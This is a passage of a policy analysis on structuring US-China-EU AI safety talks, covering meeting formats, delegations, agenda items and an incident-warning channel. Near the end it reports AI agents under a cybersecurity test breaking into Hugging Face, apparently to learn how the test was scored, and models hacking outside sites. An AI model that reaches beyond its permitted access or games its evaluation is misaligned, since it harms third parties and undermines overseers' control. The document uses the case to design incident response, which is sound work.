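| Three-party leaders, broad agenda | Very high | High, except over European armies | Low | Very high | Medium |
| Three-party regulators, narrow agenda | Low to medium | Medium in the EU and China, low in the US | Medium to high | Low | Medium |
| UN session or large summit | Low | Low | High for anything sensitive | Low | High |

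A meeting of regulators would be uneven because the US has no AI regulator like the European or Chinese ones. The US would have to send testers, who cannot compel a company to do anything.

Each additional government also makes an arrangement harder to revise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a US-China council run a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development and admit other countries later. They want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the rules stay flexible. A dialogue is much less ambitious, but the same reasoning applies to its definition of an AI incident, which officials may have to rewrite every year. MacCarthy and Schonander also start with two countries and suggest that the talks could grow into a network of specialised regulators. The drawback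 for Brussels is that if it joined late, the others would already have written the definitions.

### What a third seat has to add

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that any given partner is acting in good faith. With the same invented gains and losses as before, its options look like this:

| Meeting | Chance that all partners are sincere | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
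| Leaders, two parties | 0.60 | 6 | 18 | −3.6 |
| Experts, two parties | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Experts, three parties | 0.36 | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Experts, three parties, larger gain | 0.36 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The meeting should be between experts, not leaders. Adding a third delegation removes nearly all the value of the expert exchange, because the chance that both partners are sincere is only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Including it is justified only if it raises the gain from 2 to 4.

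The EU probably could not do that in talks on biological weapons tests, since the US and China have most of the advanced models and can test them without European help. It has more to offer on incidents. American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe must report serious incidents to the AI Office, so it may hear of an accident in one country before the other country's government does. The AI Act also defines a serious incident, while Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on a definition. If the three agreed on one reporting form, companies would not have to fill in several. The AI Office could share its definitions and forms freely, but not much of what companies tell it.

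Washington may not see the EU as the obvious third party. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) single out Britain and Japan as countries the US should turn to if cooperation with China proves impossible.

The model's figure for the harm the EU could do is probably too high. If European bad faith caused a loss of only 0.25 and left the US-China exchange otherwise intact, the EU would only have to raise the gain from 2 to about 2.3.

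The model also overstates the benefit of expert exchanges, because a gain of 2 assumes that someone at home uses what the experts learn. If only a third of what they learn reached an official who could act on it, the gain would fall to about 0.67 and the two-party exchange would be worth nothing. The model also treats each government as a single person, although a tester may be sincere when her ministry is not.

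### Experts first or leaders first?

An expert exchange is a low-stakes way to find out whether a leaders' meeting is worth the risk. Suppose that a government acting in good faith would deliver a useful exchange 90% of the time, and one acting in bad faith 30%. After a useful exchange, the probability of good faith rises from 0.6 to about 0.82, which is above the leaders' threshold of 0.75, and the value of their meeting rises from −3.6 to about 1.6. But if a government acting in bad faith could fake a useful exchange more than 45% of the time, the probability would stay below the threshold even after a successful exchange, and the leaders should still not meet. The first exchange should therefore include repeating some of the other side's tests as well as presentations.

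American and Soviet scientists took this route in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments disagreed at the time about how to verify limits on testing. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they agreed on verification rules for two treaties from the 1970s. Gorbachev had his own reasons for openness, so the scientists may deserve only part of the credit.

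Experts who meet without a mandate can share little beyond what they have already published, and no official has to read their report. Xiao notes that unofficial groups already discuss many of the technical questions, and thinks the main obstacles are political.

Leaders can remove political obstacles quickly. In Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev met with little preparation and came close to a deal to abolish their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed over Reagan's missile defence programme, and at first the meeting looked like a failure. A year later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, building on what they had discussed in Iceland. They could improvise partly because their governments had been negotiating over these weapons since 1969. American and Chinese officials have no comparable history of negotiations on AI.

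As a compromise, leaders can authorise talks between experts. Biden and Xi did so in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva six months later, and the Lima statement followed six months after that. Camp and Bachman similarly see a summit as a possible "catalyst for further dialogue". Trump and Xi took the same approach in May 2026, and unofficial contacts then helped prepare the talks. According to Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026), Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, sounded out the Chinese on American proposals. In August, Chinese officials and American participants discussed AI in Beijing at a Track 1.5 meeting, which MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes as the third in a series that began in 2023.

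Authorising experts at a trade summit requires little extra trust and permits officials to share material they would otherwise withhold.

The weakness of a leaders' endorsement is in the follow-up. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to carry it out, the endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". After the Beijing summit, Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They started after about 18 weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that in July, China still expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send.

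Leaders could shorten these delays if the text authorising the talks named the responsible officials, the date of their first meeting and a deadline for their report. With those details included, starting with leaders suits Washington and Beijing best, because their presidents meet often. The EU has no three-way summit with them, so a dialogue among all three would more likely have to begin with experts.

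### Matching ranks and skills

The delegations in Geneva were badly matched in expertise. In New York, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were well matched in rank, but neither is an AI specialist. Chen reported beforehand that Beijing might instead send Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and chips. Ding's responsibilities are closer to the subject of the talks, but he outranks He, who is Bessent's counterpart under protocol. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, were also possible participants. They had met at the G20 in North Carolina earlier that month, and Kratsios called their meeting "great".

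The Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* suggests Chinese counterparts topic by topic. The table below combines some of those suggestions with the American bodies that Asia Society describes.

| Topic | Chinese side | American side | Difficulty |
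|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards | Cyberspace Administration and its standards group | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Chinese regulator has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| Long-term direction of AI | Ministry of Science and Technology | White House science office | The American office has concentrated on promoting AI |
| Arms control and escalation | Foreign Ministry's arms control department | State Department's arms control bureau | Neither tests models |
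| Nuclear misuse | No obvious counterpart | National Nuclear Security Administration | The American tests are top secret |

Sheehan suggests the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, as the overall lead if He Lifeng does not lead himself. The commission apparently coordinates AI policy across the ministries, although Beijing has never formally announced this role. Its officials could speak with some authority because He Lifeng used to run the commission and his protégé runs it now.

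Xiao calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialised safety groups have much of the knowledge about the risks of advanced AI, but governments make policy and handle crises. Asia Society uses the same phrase for a gap inside each government. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models, but its agreements with developers are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect.

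China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, though several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make an invitation awkward.

A well-designed delegation can work around these gaps, though it cannot close them. Each side could send one senior official who can approve the next step, along with five or six specialists who do most of the talking. The senior officials would open the meeting, leave, and come back for the last hour to hear what the specialists propose to do next. At least some of the specialists should be career civil servants, because the Geneva channel did not continue after a change of president.

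### Should finance ministries lead?

Treasury has less experience of AI than several other American departments, but Bessent has advantages as a lead negotiator. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China". Their other sources said that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent. Finance officials also have a direct interest in AI hacking, because banks are likely targets. Sheehan writes that Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, was reportedly involved in setting up the dialogue, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy.

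One drawback, as Asia Society points out, is that Bessent's small staff has to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. A more serious one is that his talks with He are mainly about trade. China's Commerce Ministry said the September session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the tariff talks broke down, the AI talks could easily end too. The New York agenda was also flexible enough to cover AI, trade and rare earths in one session, so either side could have offered a concession on one issue in return for a concession on another.

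Bessent and He could keep political control while giving AI a separate working group with its own chair and meeting dates. A separate group would also make it easier to include the EU, which has no finance ministry. A Commission official responsible for AI would have more to discuss with American and Chinese AI testers than with two trade negotiators.

### Company experts

Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for the companies that build them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says the US government should work closely with developers so that its officials do not accidentally reveal trade or national security secrets. Singer adds that officials should be aware of the companies' own interests.

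Those interests are a good reason to keep company staff out of the first meetings. If Anthropic and Moonshot employees met, they would probably spend the day arguing about distillation. Chip companies have a stake in export controls, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the Beijing and Washington summits, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Engineers could instead brief their own delegation beforehand and answer written questions during the talks. Governments should consult several rival companies, since a single developer might describe its own safety method as the only sound one.

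An incident channel needs companies more directly, because the developer may be the only one who knows what its model is doing. According to one of Chen's sources, before the September talks Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese AI developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Direct contact between engineers might be faster than a government channel, but a company has a reason to play down its own accident. Developers would therefore need to notify their own government at the same time as the foreign company.

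### Host, secrecy and travel

The September talks took place at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The bank had early access to Mythos, but no Chinese institution did. There is no sign that the Chinese delegation objected to the venue, but New York has venues that are more neutral.

For official delegations, alternating between the participants' capitals is fair and simple, but researchers may need a different arrangement. Xiao wants meetings online or in third countries, and says researchers should not have to worry that taking part will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Singapore and Switzerland have both hosted AI talks with Chinese participants. Online sessions avoid travel but are easier to eavesdrop on, so they are better for discussing definitions than unpublished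 test results.

Both governments could also promise in writing that attendance alone will not count against a participant in later decisions about visas, research funding or jobs. The promise would have to bind a researcher's own government as well as the foreign one. The researcher's employer could then cite it in a complaint, though some risk would remain because a security service could always give another reason for its decision.

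Complete secrecy is unrealistic. Anonymous sources told Chen about the mid-September timing more than two weeks before the talks, while a Treasury spokesperson was still saying the two sides "may meet in October". Leaking the date was harmless, but the sources also revealed that Washington wanted to raise distillation, which gave Beijing time to prepare a rebuttal.

Unofficial talks offer a useful compromise between secrecy and openness. In October 2025, former officials and experts from the US and China held four days of off-the-record discussions in Beijing on AI, chips and other digital issues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and sets out their joint recommendations. Governments could likewise publish the dates, topics and conclusions of their talks while keeping test details and individual remarks private. They should name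 the officials but let researchers choose whether to be listed. If the EU is absent, it should receive the conclusions before the press does.

### When to choose which format

For now, a narrow US-China exchange is the best choice for most technical risks. It makes sense when trust is low, both governments recognise the danger, and each has an agency that will use the results. If either government lacks such an agency, the money for the exchange would be better spent on building one first.

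The EU should join when the subject falls under its own law and can be discussed without disclosing secrets, as incident definitions can. The United States would also have to decide which agency represents it, because the EU's AI Office can compare procedures only with an agency that has its own.

A leaders' meeting is worth holding once officials have a short text ready and only a president can settle what remains. If the leaders are already meeting about trade, that meeting is also worth using. A bargain across several issues makes sense if each side wants something the other will give up and both can check that the other has delivered, which is easier for coal than for military AI. The UN or a large summit is better for rules that many other countries must apply, such as a common form for reporting incidents, provided a smaller group has already tried them out.

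A summit of all three powers would require much more trust than they have today, or an emergency that made refusing to meet more dangerous than holding a summit that failed. An example would be an AI agent disrupting banks in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on the same morning.

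## What a first agenda should contain

Officials who have settled on a format still have to decide what to discuss. For a first meeting between governments that distrust each other, an item should pass four tests:

1. Every government in the room fears the risk, so none expects payment for discussing it.
2. The discussion gives a rival little new capability.
3. Officials can act on the outcome without a new law.
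4. The other side can see whether they have acted.

The second test favours procedures over technology. RAND suggested in 2025 that the "safer bet" with China may be to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting or ways of managing risk. The third test matters because a result that depends on Congress could take years. The fourth partly makes up for the lack of trust, because each side can check whether the other has kept its promises. For example, if Beijing promises to answer a test message every Monday, Washington will know that day whether it has.

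### The candidates

The ratings below are judgements, and several depend on how far the discussion goes into detail.

| Item | Shared fear | Little capability transferred | No new law needed | Visible progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking by non-state actors | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Only for test design | Yes | Partly |
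| Testing before release | Mostly | Partly | Yes to compare, no to require | Yes |
| Incident warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of military decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the EU has no authority | No |
| Labelling of AI content | Partly | Yes | Not in the US | Yes |
| Protection of children | Yes | Yes | Not entirely in the US | Yes |

Incident warning does best, but it depends on shared terms. A warning about "loss of control" is of little use if the recipient means something else by the phrase. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has pointed out that the Chinese have many definitions of it. Agreeing on terms does poorly on the first test because nobody fears the lack of a glossary, but officials could draft a short one in a morning.

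On hacking, Xiao proposes that the two governments agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. Naming a category such as hospitals reveals nothing useful to an attacker, unlike a list of particular hospitals and the software they run. Progress would be hard to see, since attacks might fall in a given year only because criminals had chosen other targets.

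According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments could start with small agreements acceptable to everyone, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the weapons since 1975 and has no inspectors. Comparing test methods is a more modest aim, but specialists could start on it immediately.

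Testing before release is easier to observe. According to figures from the research group Concordia, cited in a Jewish World Review column, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year. Anyone can repeat the count next year, although a published result may still come from a poor test.

Human control of military decisions fails the fourth test because neither side can see how the other's officers use their software. The two militaries also have their own talks. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Officers in those talks are better placed than AI testers to work out what human control should mean in practice.

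The last two items are the least sensitive. Sheehan describes China's rules for labelling AI-generated content as an end-to-end system, and the EU has its own disclosure rules. Xiao wants compatible watermarks, so that a platform in one country could read a label added in another. Xiao also lists "coordinated responses" to AI-generated disinformation. These are a riskier subject than label formats, and Western officials should decline to discuss them, because Chinese rules already require companies to dispel rumours and the authorities decide what counts as a rumour.

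China has strict rules on children's use of companion chatbots, and American candidates campaigned on the same worry in November. The issue is also partly cross-border, because the Chinese developer MiniMax makes Talkie, a companion app with many American users. Still, each government can protect children at home without consulting the others, so the topic can pass all four tests and not be worth an hour of a first meeting. A written exchange of rules would be enough for both child protection and labels.

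### What the experts would put on it

Chinese proposals tend to be broader than American ones. Xiao borrows three groups of risks from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks to society. Xiao considers misuse the most promising area for early cooperation. Systemic risks are, in Xiao's view, the easiest area in which to show goodwill because they include risks to children, jobs and education.

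*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) starts with nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control, and could later extend it to other strategic weapons. They would also look for the risks at each step of nuclear operations. This is more useful than repeating the principle, because software that sorts satellite images poses a different danger from software that recommends a launch. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would leave much of the detail to unofficial talks for now. The paper also proposes a long list of civilian topics, including unemployment, disaster forecasting and early warning of epidemics.

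Cai (2026) writes in *Shared safety responsibility* that China could exchange testing methods and work towards compatible formats for results. It could not accept one country's own test results as an international standard, or safety checks that become "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". China would therefore probably refuse an American request to inspect a Chinese model, but it might explain how a Chinese laboratory chooses its test questions.

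China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions shortly before the September talks. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second was that the US show its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has mostly met the second condition already, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, because neither is a federal rule and the administration still keeps its framework for testing models secret.

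The American lists are shorter but differ more in ambition. MacCarthy and Schonander want the parties to discuss a few technical risks and make no promises. R Street would add crisis channels and work towards a consensus on military AI. The Center for American Progress makes loss of control the central topic and wants both sides to discuss how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. Bessent had already said on 8 September that the US could not pause because China would not.

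Limits on AI development should wait for a later agenda. Such limits could become very demanding. For example, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and would monitor the world's AI chips to enforce the ban. That proposal fails the third test for all three parties. The first agenda can still include loss of control over AI, because specialists can discuss an actual case of it without negotiating limits on development.

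The Center for American Progress also wants both countries to publish their latest research on controlling AI, arguing that it gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage. This is doubtful because safety research can also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Governments could encourage publication case by case, but a blanket promise would fail the second test.

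Nearly all the proposed agendas include misuse by non-state actors, testing methods or incidents, and most include all three. Jobs and development appear mainly on the Chinese lists. American officials may regard them as padding, but a government has less reason to return to the talks if none of its own subjects are on the agenda.

### Which items suit the EU

The EU has most to offer on terms and incident reports. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

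The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports on high-risk systems as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the Commission has also drafted a standard form and pointed to the work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* lets countries use one reporting format while responding in their own way, which is about as much as a three-party dialogue could achieve.

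However, China does not belong to the OECD and would dislike adopting a form it had no part in writing. Cai names the International Organization for Standardization among the bodies that should have a role in AI governance. Standards bodies from China, the US and EU countries are all members, so they could propose the same form there.

Labels and the protection of children are suitable topics for the EU too, but it lacks authority over military decisions. The EU's AI Office could usefully compare biological test methods, but the US and China will probably want to find out first what they are willing to tell each other.

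### Chips, open models and access to Mythos

The usual American advice is to exclude export controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to the best American models from the first agenda. Discussing any of them would turn an exchange of information into a negotiation. Chip controls also fail the first test, because Washington sees them as protection while Beijing sees them as the danger. The officials who evaluate models could not change the controls.

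American restrictions and chips are the subjects Beijing most wants to discuss. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation took a firm stance against the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, and chips were still among Xi's main requests in September 2026. If Washington removes these subjects, China may see the remaining agenda as a list of American worries. Beijing could correct that by publishing its own agenda.

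Both arguments are right, so the subjects need a place outside the technical sessions. Each delegation could list its complaints on one page, and the senior officials would pass these lists to the trade negotiators without debate. The same rule has to apply to American complaints, so if chips are off the agenda, distillation has to be off it too. Washington may find this harder to accept than Beijing finds the exclusion of chips.

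A first meeting should limit its discussion of open-weight models to safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to give up open models, which they note the Trump administration itself encourages, but they would discuss how to make them more secure. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, goes further and sees a converging interest in overseeing the most advanced open models. This is plausible, since a criminal in either country can download a model from the other. But "oversight" could mean anything from a shared test to a veto over releases, which is too broad for a first meeting.

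Access to Mythos and its successors is the easiest item to exclude, because neither Anthropic nor the US government will grant it soon. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive". But China can get some of what it wants without access. If an American model finds a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals use, someone can tell the maker without handing over the model. Xiao includes such notices among the uses of a communication channel.

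Sharing information about security flaws also carries risks. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that China's intelligence services benefit from these reports. Anyone who tells a Chinese company about a flaw may therefore also be telling the Chinese state. American agencies, too, keep some flaws secret for their own use. A first exchange could start with flaws that already have a fix.

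### What earlier hotlines teach

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create an incident channel but have published no rules for it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington still relied on a messenger to take its telegrams to the telegraph office. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the next year.

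The US-Soviet hotline was a teleprinter link. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and operators regularly sent test messages. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967. A second agreement in 1971 specified some of the events that required a warning, such as nuclear accidents and certain missile launches.

Ruhl suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement, with notice of major training runs and new military systems. Accidents are a better subject for a first meeting than training runs, because companies treat their training plans as secret and Trump has revoked the order that required them to tell the US government about them.

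The US and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. In 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack, the top US general reportedly used the military hotline to reassure his counterpart. But China has ignored such hotlines in a crisis, as it did during the 2023 balloon incident. An article on China-US Focus concludes that an AI hotline would be "of questionable value".

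One common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak until their leaders have decided what to say. Another is that Beijing does not want American forces operating near China and thinks crisis lines make it safer for them to do so. The second reason applies less to an accident at an AI company, but the first could easily apply, so duty officers need standing permission to confirm that they have received a message.

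The channel should begin with warnings rather than questions, which are useless without an answer. Beijing can act on an American warning without replying to it.

### How the channel could work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*, from an industry group, separates three activities that governments easily confuse. Information sharing covers weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Incident reporting means telling an authority what happened. Incident response takes place in real time between those dealing with the problem and those it affects. A channel between governments is mainly for incident response, so governments cannot wait for a complete report before using it.

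A workable definition of an incident might be an event in which an AI system escapes its operator's control or helps an attacker, and which could seriously harm another country or look to it like a deliberate attack. An AI agent inside a Chinese power company's network would count, but distillation or bad medical advice from a chatbot would not.

How strictly officials apply the definition matters as much as its wording. Suppose American developers have 1,000 incidents a year, of which five matter to China:

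| Rule | Important incidents sent | Other incidents sent | Share of messages that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5 of 5 | 50 of 995 | 9% |
| Narrow | 4 of 5 | 5 of 995 | 44% |

Chinese duty officers might stop taking the messages seriously under the broad rule, but they would miss a serious incident every year under the narrow one. A broad rule with two levels of urgency seems the best compromise, because the less urgent messages would also give both sides practice.

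In an emergency, the developer tells its own government, whose duty desk contacts the desk on the other side. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which can operate long before the two countries agree on anything more elaborate. The American desk needs staff who can reach developers at any hour, and the Chinese desk needs the authority to reply. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, IAPS would adapt the existing defence communication lines so that accident reports do not go to officials who handle chatbots.

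American developers have no general federal duty to report, so the US government would depend on voluntary agreements with them. Officials can open the channel without a new law, but they may need one to make sure it carries everything important.

The EU's deadlines of 2 to 15 days are reasonable for a report but too long for a warning. A developer could have one hour after confirming an incident to tell its government, which would then have two hours to warn the other side. The recipient would confirm receipt within 30 minutes, and updates would follow every 12 hours.

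The sender of an incident warning could withhold the model's name, how an attacker got in and how the incident was detected, but should say whether the danger continues and what the recipient needs to protect. The form should also distinguish "unknown" from "withheld", because officials who mix up the two will look dishonest later.

The most delicate line on the form is a statement that no government ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it could say the same, but the sender can make the statement more credible by adding the network addresses from which the system is operating. A real attacker would be reluctant to share them, because the victim could use them to block the attack.

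### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, before the channel existed, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress.

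If the AI channel had existed, it would not have been used at first, because the attack would have looked to Hugging Face like the work of any skilled hacker. The channel's time limit would have started when OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI would then have told Hugging Face and the US government within an hour.

American officials would then have had to decide whether the break-in concerned China. Hugging Face is an American company, so they could have argued that it did not. But Chinese developers publish many of their models there, and in the first hours nobody could have been sure that the agents had stopped or had left those files alone. A warning would have been justified, and by the third hour Beijing could have received something like this:

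| Field | First message |
|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents under test at a US company broke into a platform that hosts AI models |
| Does it continue? | Unknown |
| Did a government order it? | No |
| Could it affect you? | Possibly, because Chinese developers keep files there |
| What should you do? | Check those files for changes |
| How did the agents get in? | Withheld |
| Next update | In 12 hours |

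The Chinese desk would have confirmed receipt, passed the advice to its developers and asked whether the agents had reached any computers in China. It might also have had something to offer, since the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its defence came, according to Xiao, from the company Z.ai. However, Hugging Face needed no government's help to download the model.

The EU could have been the last of the three to find out about the incident. Even if its Code covered a model still under test, which is debatable, OpenAI would have had at least two days to report, perhaps as many as 15. The AI Office would probably have learned of the incident from the press. An agreement that lets either government copy a warning to the EU would take almost no effort and remove most of that delay.

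Washington would have had reasons to stay silent. The message would have embarrassed a leading American company and revealed to Beijing a weakness that others might still exploit. Leaving out the method of entry would have avoided exposing the weakness, and the embarrassing story became public within the month anyway.

The incident is still a useful case study. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief the Chinese on it and take questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks a good way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing". OpenAI's lawyers may object while state investigations continue, so the briefing might have to stick to published facts, but even those would let both sides test a definition on a real event.

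### A model agenda for one day

The following agenda assumes that the delegations exchanged short papers two weeks before the meeting. The EU attends in the morning, when the subjects fall under its own law and can be discussed with little secret information.

| Time | Item | Present | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opening by senior officials, who exchange complaints in writing | All three | One page from each side for the trade negotiators |
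| 9:30 | Briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, with questions | All three | An agreed timeline of the published facts |
| 10:30 | Shared terms | All three | Ten definitions, with disagreements marked |
| 11:30 | Form for reporting incidents | All three | A two-page draft to try out for six months |
| 13:30 | Incident channel | US and China | Contact points, a first-message form and the date of the first test |
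| 15:00 | Comparison groups in biological tests | US and China | A list of differences in method |
| 16:15 | Protection of critical infrastructure from criminals | US and China | Three categories to protect, such as hospitals |
| 17:00 | Senior officials return | All three | A joint text, the next meeting date and a deadline for exchanging rules on labels and children |

Asking the Europeans to leave at lunch and return at five is a little awkward. They could spend the afternoon going through the reporting form field by field with technical staff from the US and Chinese delegations.

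The joint text should be short and identical in English and Chinese, apart from the name of the technology if the two governments still cannot agree on one. The delegations should test the channel within a week, while everyone remembers who is supposed to answer. If the morning overruns, they should drop the infrastructure session first and the biological one second. They should keep the full 90 minutes for the channel, because an accident could happen before they meet again.
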